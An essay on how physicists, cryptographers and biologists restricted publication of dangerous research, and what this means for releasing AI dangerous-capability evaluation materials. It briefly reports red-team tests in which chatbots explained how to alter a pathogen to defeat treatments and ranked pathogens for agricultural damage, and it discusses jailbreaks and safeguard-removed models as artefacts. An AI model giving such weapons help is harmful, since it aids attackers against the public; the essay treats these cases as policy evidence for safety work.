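# How other sciences have controlled the disclosure of dangerous research, and what AI evaluation can learn from them

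## What is controlled disclosure, and which AI evaluation materials does it concern?

Controlled disclosure means limiting who sees a piece of research, how much they see, or when they see it, because the research could help someone do serious harm. Physicists, cryptographers, biologists, conservationists and software security researchers have each practised some form of it. People who run dangerous-capability evaluations now face the same problem. These evaluations test whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

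Suppose a team finds that a model answers hard laboratory questions about a dangerous virus as well as an expert, and wants to warn governments and the public. Such a finding is now plausible. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while human experts score about 22%. The test covers laboratory troubleshooting and excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If the team publishes only the score, readers cannot tell whether the questions were difficult, whether they were relevant to making a weapon, or whether the answers would work in a laboratory. Readers need the questions and answers to judge this, but an attacker would want them too.

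The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported that an AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test its chatbot before release. Relman told the newspaper that the chatbot had explained how to alter a well-known pathogen so that treatments would fail, and how to release it in a public transit system. He asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from saying which chatbot it was. Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen of their conversations with chatbots. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts, some of whom found parts of them realistic or useful to a skilled attacker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. Readers could not judge this for themselves because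 the article left out the details they would have needed.

### Information hazards, attention hazards and dual use

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The danger may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea. A capable physicist who learns that fission can power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and even a demonstration that a bomb is possible helps, without any technical details.

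An attention hazard arises when publication points would-be attackers to an idea, even one already in print. On Bostrom's account, adversaries have countless ways to do harm and do not know which would work best, so anyone who singles out a promising one does part of their search for them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that Japan took Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that such weapons were worth having. A Google spokesperson told The New York Times that the chats contained publicly available information and were not harmful, but public availability does not establish that they were harmless. In one of the chats, Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they would do to the cattle industry. Such a ranking may shorten an attacker's search even if it uses only published facts.

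Removing technical detail does little to reduce an attention hazard, because the headline alone can create it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with a model's help, and described the finding itself as an attention hazard. The researchers still published it, in aggregate and without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hold back governance and access controls.

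Research is dual-use when its results can be used for both good and harm. Knowledge of a pandemic virus, for example, can help health agencies develop countermeasures or help an attacker make a weapon. Lewis and colleagues point out that even an account of how a common drug works could help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it. There is therefore no clear line between dangerous biology and the rest. The narrower term dual-use research of concern refers to life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Much of the debate about it has been about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission.

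### What AI evaluations produce

An evaluation artefact is anything that an AI evaluation uses or produces. Some artefacts come from elicitation, which uses techniques such as careful prompting, added software tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Others are jailbreaks, which are inputs or techniques that make a model give help its safeguards should block.

| Artefact | What its release could do | What science loses if it stays private |
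|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answer keys | Supply expert answers to hazardous problems; spoil the test for later models | Outsiders cannot judge whether the test is hard or relevant |
| Transcripts of model answers | Pass on the model's instructions, including ideas an attacker had not thought of | Readers cannot tell real help from plausible-sounding text |
| Elicitation methods | Show an attacker how to get more out of the same model | Other teams cannot reproduce a score, or tell a weak model from a weak effort |
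| Modified models, for instance with safeguards trained away | Put a ready-made capability in the hands of people who could not afford to build it | Nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions |
| Threat models (who might attack, by what route, and where AI would help) | Serve as the outline of a plan | Readers cannot see which danger a test stands for |
| Jailbreaks | Open a model, and sometimes its competitors, to anyone who copies the text | Other developers cannot test their defences |
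| Scores | Point attackers to the weakest model or the most promising field | Governments and the public cannot compare models or follow a trend |

A leak can spoil an AI test, because the questions can enter a model's training data and make its later scores misleading. Evaluators call this contamination. It has no real counterpart in biology, since a leak does not change a virus sequence. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) observes that the more of a benchmark is public, the harder it is to show that models did not train on it. Evaluators therefore have a reason to keep even harmless questions private, and outsiders may not know whether material is withheld because it is dangerous or to prevent contamination.

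How sensitive an artefact is also depends on what the test found. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts such artefacts into tiers for the public, trusted experts and the parties directly responsible, and marks many of them as dependent on results. A test description is of little use to an attacker if the model failed the test, but if the model scored highly, an attacker can use it to work out where to look. The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about elicitation methods, which many of them wanted made public.

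### Why publish, and why hold back

The strongest reason to publish is that other people can then check the work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, says that companies' reports on their models frequently omit basic details of method, so readers can neither judge the tests nor repeat them. It cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions data and the years in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying results about its painkiller Vioxx. The comparison matters even if nothing similar has happened in AI, because an AI company that tests its own model is also selling it. Outside checking also seems to be uncommon in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found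 none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot in which one person coded the papers, and on Navaie's own figures the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

Openness also helps defenders. Lewis and colleagues argue that secrecy makes well-meaning people more likely to misuse something by accident and less able to respond to an attack. Scientists have a career incentive to publish, since universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which is mainly about when publication helps attackers more than defenders, notes that openness lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on, and that nobody can hold a laboratory to account without some knowledge of its work.

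However, nobody can take a publication back. Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure decision for their benchmark as irreversible, and judged the material by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. Lewis and colleagues likewise treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. The argument is strongest where no defence exists. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, but Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, warns that a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA orders may have no fix.

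Researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or who publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For that reason, they often measure harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the other relevant data. As a result, the size of the risk remains very uncertain, which makes it harder to say how much secrecy is justified.

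Different reasons for openness require different readers. A handful of competent reviewers can check a virology test. For a defence to be developed, only the one company that can build it may need the information. Public accountability requires a wide audience, but that audience seldom needs the name of a pathogen. Disclosure "need not be binary", as Millett puts it, and most of the practical argument is about arrangements between publication and secrecy.

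### From full publication to silence

Researchers who publish in full release their methods, data and results together. In software security, full disclosure means, more narrowly, that the finder of a flaw publishes all its details at once, without waiting for a fix. Authors normally decide whether to publish in full, along with a journal's editors in academic science. AI companies issue their own model reports without needing an editor's agreement. Researchers can also publish only part of their work. Shevlane and Dafoe list insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools as things that AI researchers can release separately. Almost anyone can use a finished tool, including people who lack the expertise to make much use of an insight alone.

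Delay means publishing the same content at a later date. An embargo is an agreed period during which those who know of a finding keep it private. In Navaie's version, researchers announce at once that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or a remedy exists. Authors can choose to delay, or a journal, funder or government can ask them to. Delay protects people only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk, and the protection can end early through rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same flaw or result.

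A delay is most useful to whoever can fix the problem, so it often goes together with a private report. Security researchers call this combination coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The recipient still decides how much to repair. For example, after Relman's tests, the company added some safeguards to its chatbot, but he thought they were insufficient, and his confidentiality agreement prevented him from publicly naming the company.

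Redaction means publishing a work without its hazardous details. Authors usually make the cuts, sometimes because a journal or government has asked. McCaslin and colleagues invented an example of a redacted test item. Readers learn that the task is to write a laboratory protocol to enhance a pathogen, that a good answer had four protocol steps totalling about 600 words, and that the item is of medium difficulty. The word "redacted" replaces the pathogen, the gene and the steps. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much dangerous biomedical detail models reveal, uses abstract placeholders for the same kinds of details and releases its scoring rubric and analysis code without restriction. Readers can follow the logic of such a test, but they have to trust the tester that the model's answers were correct.

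A team can also publish a result at reduced precision. Maple and colleagues give each of the eight models in their benchmark an overall grade, but report results for particular hazards, such as indiscriminate weapons, only for all eight together. This keeps both attackers and customers from learning which model gives out the most information about weapons. The team pools these results partly for secrecy and partly because its measurements are not yet accurate enough to support finer ones. It plans to publish more detail once it can include margins of error, but expects to keep the weapons results pooled.

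Vetted access gives restricted material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The holder usually does the checking and so chooses its own examiners. MLCommons, the membership organisation behind the jailbreak benchmark, shows its full evidence only to authorised auditors and trusted researchers; the one review that Maple and colleagues mention came from a member organisation. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government AI safety institute, read the omitted details and add a statement to the company's public report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a trade-off for companies, in which telling evaluators more about training data, safeguards and internal tests makes the evaluation more accurate but exposes more sensitive information.

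Finally, a finding may stay unpublished. An individual can choose to withhold it, as the geneticist Kevin Esvelt did with some of his chatbot conversations, which he thought too dangerous to share even with The New York Times. A company can prevent publication by contract, and a state can do so by classification or export control. Clumsy attempts at suppression tend to draw attention to the material. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Withholding findings also distorts the record if the unwelcome results are the ones left out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, therefore asks evaluators to explain any limits on publication and how they deal with the risk of unreported tests.

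Several parties often hold the same information, and any of them can release it. Millett calls vulnerability reporting a classic example of the unilateralist's curse, in which one actor can cause an outcome that the rest of the community does not want. If nine groups keep quiet about a jailbreak and a tenth posts it, the jailbreak becomes public. Funders can intervene before there is anything to leak, and Lewis and colleagues favour decisions at that stage where researchers can foresee the hazard.

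Navaie worries about the opposite abuse, in which "information hazard" becomes a cover for selective secrecy, and proposes a committee for each restriction. The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would sign a statement of who might misuse the material, how much harm could follow, whether milder measures would be enough, which level of disclosure applies and when they will review the decision. Their names would appear in a public log, and other parties could challenge the decision. Where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company could replace the outside expert with its internal safety team, which weakens the check on the organisations with the most to gain from secrecy. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer.

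## What happened when physicists and cryptographers were asked to hold back papers?

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists tried to keep research that could lead to an atomic bomb out of journals. They had no legal or government backing, and the attempt failed within weeks. A second attempt in 1940 succeeded. About forty years later, American cryptographers accepted a similar arrangement with an intelligence agency that several of them had good reason to distrust. Researchers could have refused in all three cases, so the cases show what persuades them to hold a paper back.

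### The pact that failed in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had worried about the problem since 1933. He saw that if a neutron striking an atom could release two more, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would multiply. Nobody yet knew of an atom that behaved this way. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that in 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. Britain's leading physicists showed little enthusiasm. They thought the chain reaction unworkable, which it was with the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

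In January 1939 physicists learned of fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom in two. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many further neutrons the splitting atom released. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted the work kept secret and had a colleague, Isidor Rabi, put this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

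On 2 February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he correctly believed to be working on fission. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He said a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on steps, but he did not ask Joliot to do anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

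The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that "after all this is a democracy" and agreed to go along with the majority. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would be forced to withhold his results too, since they could read his work but he could not read theirs.

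The full plan went to Paris by telegram on 31 March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing each paper until they were certain it would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, signed the telegram because he was a close friend of Hans Halban, one of Joliot's two main collaborators.

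Support came quickly from elsewhere. Two prominent British physicists promised to back the scheme, and their colleagues expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington that had also detected neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold its future papers, and the organisers enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, the most respected atomic physicist of the day, doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep such a secret, but he went along. By early April, the French were the main holdouts.

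### Why the French published

Joliot's group cabled on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. An American news service had announced in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium, so the French wrongly thought the secret was out. The Washington neutrons appeared seconds after fission, as a by-product, and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by return cable and asked again. Joliot replied that he thought they should publish now. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the journal printed it on 22 April.

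Weart pieced together the group's other reasons from documents and its members' recollections. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The group thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power much closer, and they needed to publish first to raise money for power research. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia laboratory. A letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have convinced them. They also did not expect manuscripts circulating in four countries to stay out of German and Soviet hands.

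Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard with his own explanation. He agreed with a pact in principle but said it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. There were fewer of these than he thought. According to Weart, Columbia was the only other group then attempting the French experiment, although both groups imagined that laboratories everywhere were racing them. The two groups might have kept quiet for some time if each had known that it had only one rival, which was willing to wait.

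George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to publish, partly because of another false alarm. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard had told the physicist about them and sworn him to secrecy.

The French estimate had immediate effects. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and begin experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off officially supported research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The paper was an attention hazard because, although it contained no bomb design, it persuaded people who already knew about fission that a chain reaction was worth government funding.

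Withholding the Paris results would probably not have delayed other physicists for long. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing of fission. A pact could have kept the measurements secret, but any competent physicist could still have thought of a chain reaction.

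### The committee that worked in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to address secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already begun to do so, one paper at a time. He asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own calculations on a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of carbon, but Pegram now took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that should also undergo fission. The element was plutonium,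 the easier route to a bomb, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

This method depended on Szilard hearing about each paper in time. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with fission and did not mean to defy the physicists who were holding back papers. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and the incident helped settle the argument in favour of a proper review.

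Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, had already started a system for reviewing papers before publication. Smyth (1945) describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project. When a journal editor doubted whether a paper should appear, he sent it to Breit, either directly or through the chairman of a general Reference Committee. Breit usually circulated it to a small subcommittee on uranium, whose members included Pegram and Eugene Wigner, a friend of Szilard's, and then told the editor the outcome. The subcommittee cleared some papers as harmless and held others. No law obliged anyone to take part. Smyth called the arrangement very successful. It still nominally existed in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and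 hardly any papers came in.

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces the later system of nuclear secrecy to these efforts. He argues that Szilard's failed campaign got physicists thinking concretely about security and led to the first serious system of review. Between 1939 and 1943, control passed gradually from individuals to journals, then to a civilian agency, and finally to the Army. The people who built the early arrangements expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

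Withholding papers and cutting text also gave information away. Ord reports that Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and choke the reaction, but officials cut it from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the missing sentence that the problem mattered.

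### Did the silence slow Germany down?

Several discoveries together showed how to build an atomic bomb. Weart lists the main ones, and they divide fairly clearly into those that scientists published and those they withheld.

| Finding | Where scientists reached it | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium (December 1938) | Germany, Denmark, Sweden | Yes |
| Each fission releases two or three neutrons (March 1939) | US, France | Yes |
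| The rare form uranium-235 is the part that undergoes fission (1939) | US | Yes |
| A reactor can sustain itself, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons (June 1939 to February 1940) | US, France, Germany, Soviet Union | No |
| Carbon is such a material (spring 1940) | US | No |
| A reactor can produce plutonium, which also undergoes fission (spring 1940) | US | No |
| It is possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb (spring 1940) | UK | No |

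Germany already knew the general idea of a reactor, because Werner Heisenberg had worked it out there. Weart's case for the value of secrecy rests mainly on carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily, while absorbing very few of them. The two practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, and this was the measurement that Pegram made him withhold. German physicists later concluded the opposite from their own experiment, gave up graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published.

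Later work has undermined this. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the results in the German reports. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure means fewer lost neutrons. One German calculation put the maximum for a workable reactor at 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured 9.2 for the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They then subtracted what they took to be the effect of impurities and got about 7.5 for carbon itself. Fermi's secret figure was 3.0. Park and colleagues put the true value at about 3.2, but they think Fermi came so close only because of errors in the design of his experiment.

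Bothe would have learned from a published figure of 3.0 that something in his graphite other than carbon was absorbing neutrons. But Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, worked that out within months, finding about seven parts per million of boron, a very strong absorber. The German Army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but rejected graphite because it thought purer material was practically impossible to make. American physicists had a similar problem until the winter of 1941–42, when they found an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

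Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) also defend the German choice of heavy water in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*. They regard Bothe's measurement as correct, whereas Park and colleagues calculate that his figure for the graphite was roughly 20 per cent too high. Both teams think he was right to rule the material out. Ord follows the older account, in which the Germans never discovered their error, but notes that Soviet physicists published the qualities of graphite as a moderator in the *Physical Review* itself in 1940, and that nobody who needed the information seems to have noticed. An earlier hint under Fermi's name might have sent German chemists looking for purer graphite sooner. But they lacked the coke to make it, so withholding Fermi's paper probably made little difference to them.

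According to Popp and colleagues, German scientists read McMillan and Abelson's letter in June 1940 and learned that element 94, plutonium, does form. Anyone who knew the published theory of fission could then infer that it might serve as bomb material. The German Army's 1942 review discussed the new material's prospects at length, but the discovery had not changed the actual research.

On this account, Germany mainly lacked the last item in the table. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, worked out how a uranium bomb could function, and they sent a secret memorandum to the British government instead of a paper to a journal. Popp and colleagues find that no German physicist wrote an equivalent, though several could have, and that without one the state had no basis for a decision. If secrecy did slow Germany, withholding this memorandum is a more likely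 reason than withholding the graphite measurement. But Germany's failure to build a bomb could have many causes, and Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that it is not strong evidence that secrecy worked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, concludes similarly that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the project was so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

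### Secret from birth: the Atomic Energy Act and *The Progressive*

After the war the United States replaced voluntary silence with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data, covering how to make or use atomic weapons and the special nuclear material they need. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such information as essentially "born classified". It is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be. This applies even to the ideas of a private citizen who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

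The government tested this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used public sources and interviews to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data regardless of its sources, and a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction that stopped publication. Some months later, a newspaper printed a letter by a different author containing similar information. The government abandoned the case and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ever decided whether the government may restrict knowledge that a citizen has put together from public sources.

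The injunction restrained the one publisher it named, but it could not stop other people from assembling the same facts, and they learned from the lawsuit that there was something to assemble. Wellerstein observes that plans of the bomb's inner workings now appear in children's schoolbooks and on the internet. He takes this as a sign of the limits of secrecy, though it does not follow that the published plans let anyone build the weapon. Someone who understands the principle still needs fissile material and an industry, which were always the expensive part.

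### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s advanced cryptography in the United States belonged largely to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then university researchers began to invent strong codes of their own, among them public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The clash that followed is the subject of Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to a National Academies report. (Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant to the panel behind that report, is not the nuclear historian Wellerstein.)

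In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium with several important papers on cryptography when it received a letter warning that the talks could expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The letter's author, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The institute held the symposium anyway. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would support the speaker, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

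The government also had a stronger tool, the patent secrecy order. George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. It did not say why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused an outcry in the press, and the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978.

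A quieter dispute was over who should fund cryptography research. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most academic research of this kind, agreed to show the NSA its cryptography proposals but said it would disregard objections that came without reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote that two proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would probably yield results that would seriously harm national security if published openly. The NSA offered to fund the work instead. According to the National Research Council, taking over the field's funding would have let the agency review every proposal for secrecy. The White House eventually decided that both agencies should continue to fund cryptography.

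The NSF gave Adleman his grant on the new condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold it back for up to sixty days while the government decided. MIT, Rivest's university, thought this condition conflicted with its own policy and was unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. MIT negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

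The government had legitimate worries. Foreign states could adopt published codes that the NSA would struggle to break, or learn from a paper that their existing codes were weak. American equipment also stayed in use for decades, some of it since shortly after the Second World War, so a theoretical advance could shorten the life of machines already in the field. But banks and businesses increasingly depended on electronic communication and needed good encryption to protect themselves against fraud and sabotage. Wallerstein accepts that too much secrecy could therefore damage the security it was meant to protect.

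### The voluntary review scheme

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Without security clearances, they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary, so they adopted the working hypothesis that some was. They considered compulsory review but rejected it because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

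Under the scheme they proposed, the NSA first consults the technical societies about which research areas to cover. It then invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal. The agency returns each paper promptly and explains, as far as it can, any change, deletion or delay it would like. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal has to comply.

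By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It saw a security problem in two, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the procedure was still in effect, that there had been only a few requests for changes, and that there was apparently no lasting chilling effect on academic research. These figures are little help in judging how much harm the scheme prevented, because they cover only papers whose authors chose to send them, and an author with something to hide from the NSA could decline to take part.

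Davida, whose device had been under the secrecy order, was the only member of the group to dissent. In a minority report he opposed any restraint. He did not think anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government control. By 1996 these fears had not come true.

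The NSA was dissatisfied for the opposite reason. It worried about the precedent, and about reviewing a paper for security while a journal was already reviewing it for publication. Above all, it feared a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that would slip through and do serious damage. It expected this danger to grow as private companies drew more people into the field. A good record on ordinary papers doesn't address this fear, because a single paper that nobody submitted could do the harm.

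Wallerstein gave three reasons why the scheme might not suit other sciences. First, cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than a hundred papers a year. Second, the NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself, so it could tell how a paper would affect its own work. Third, problem papers were rare. The United States later created an advisory board to look at risky papers in biology, which is a far larger field with no agency in a comparable position.

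### Why researchers agreed or refused

Having few groups to persuade helped, but it was not enough. The 1939 pact failed even though only two groups were in the critical race, while Breit's committee covered a whole country's physicists. Breit did not need to win over each laboratory, because nearly every important American physics paper went through a few editors. The cryptography scheme had no such editorial control and relied on authors who knew each other. Breit's approach cannot stop anyone who can publish without an editor, and in the *Progressive* case a second publisher was enough to defeat the government's injunction.

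Who made the request mattered a good deal. Szilard was right about the danger in 1939, but he had no post and little standing, and the one colleague who might have persuaded the physicists in Paris had written without mentioning secrecy. Breit could write to editors as a member of the National Academy. The NSA started with plenty of authority but little trust, and its habit of withholding its reasons made the distrust worse, even when the reasons were good. In the 1970s it recommended changes to the Data Encryption Standard, a code for government and commercial use, and outsiders suspected a hidden trapdoor. The National Research Council notes that the shorter key clearly weakened the code, but that some of the other changes appear to have strengthened it against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about. The review scheme addressed part of the distrust by providing written explanations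 and an appeal panel on which the agency's appointees were a minority.

Researchers also needed assurance that withholding papers would not damage their careers. The 1939 telegram offered a dated submission as proof of priority, but a French group needed a published result to show investors. Szilard recognized the problem and told the uranium committee that young physicists should be compensated for giving up publication, perhaps with a salary supplement from a special fund. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Some authors waited years for publication. Glenn Seaborg's group sent the *Physical Review* two letters on its discovery of plutonium, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021) of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. The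 cryptographers gave up much less, because the NSA read their papers at the same time as the journals.

Someone also has to recognise that a paper is dangerous. McMillan and Abelson did not see what their own result meant for a bomb. Breit's subcommittee could have told them because its members knew the secret work, and the NSA had the same advantage in cryptography. In both cases, the reviewers who knew enough to judge a paper also had a stake in the decision, which is why the cryptographers wanted an appeal and Davida wanted no review at all.

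War may explain the success of 1940 better than any of this. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit as German troops were overrunning France. He said he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now essentially on a war footing. The cryptographers agreed to their scheme in peacetime, but it let them publish whatever they liked.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

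The National Academies panel for which Wallerstein wrote concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would inhibit science and eventually weaken American technology, and thereby harm security. It recommended limits on the use of contract clauses to control scientific information. In September 1985, President Reagan settled the question for most federally funded research by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. Where national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and agencies may not add restrictions to unclassified results unless a statute provides for them. The directive therefore rules out many restrictions short of classification, such as the NSF's sixty-day condition, but does not affect purely voluntary arrangements.

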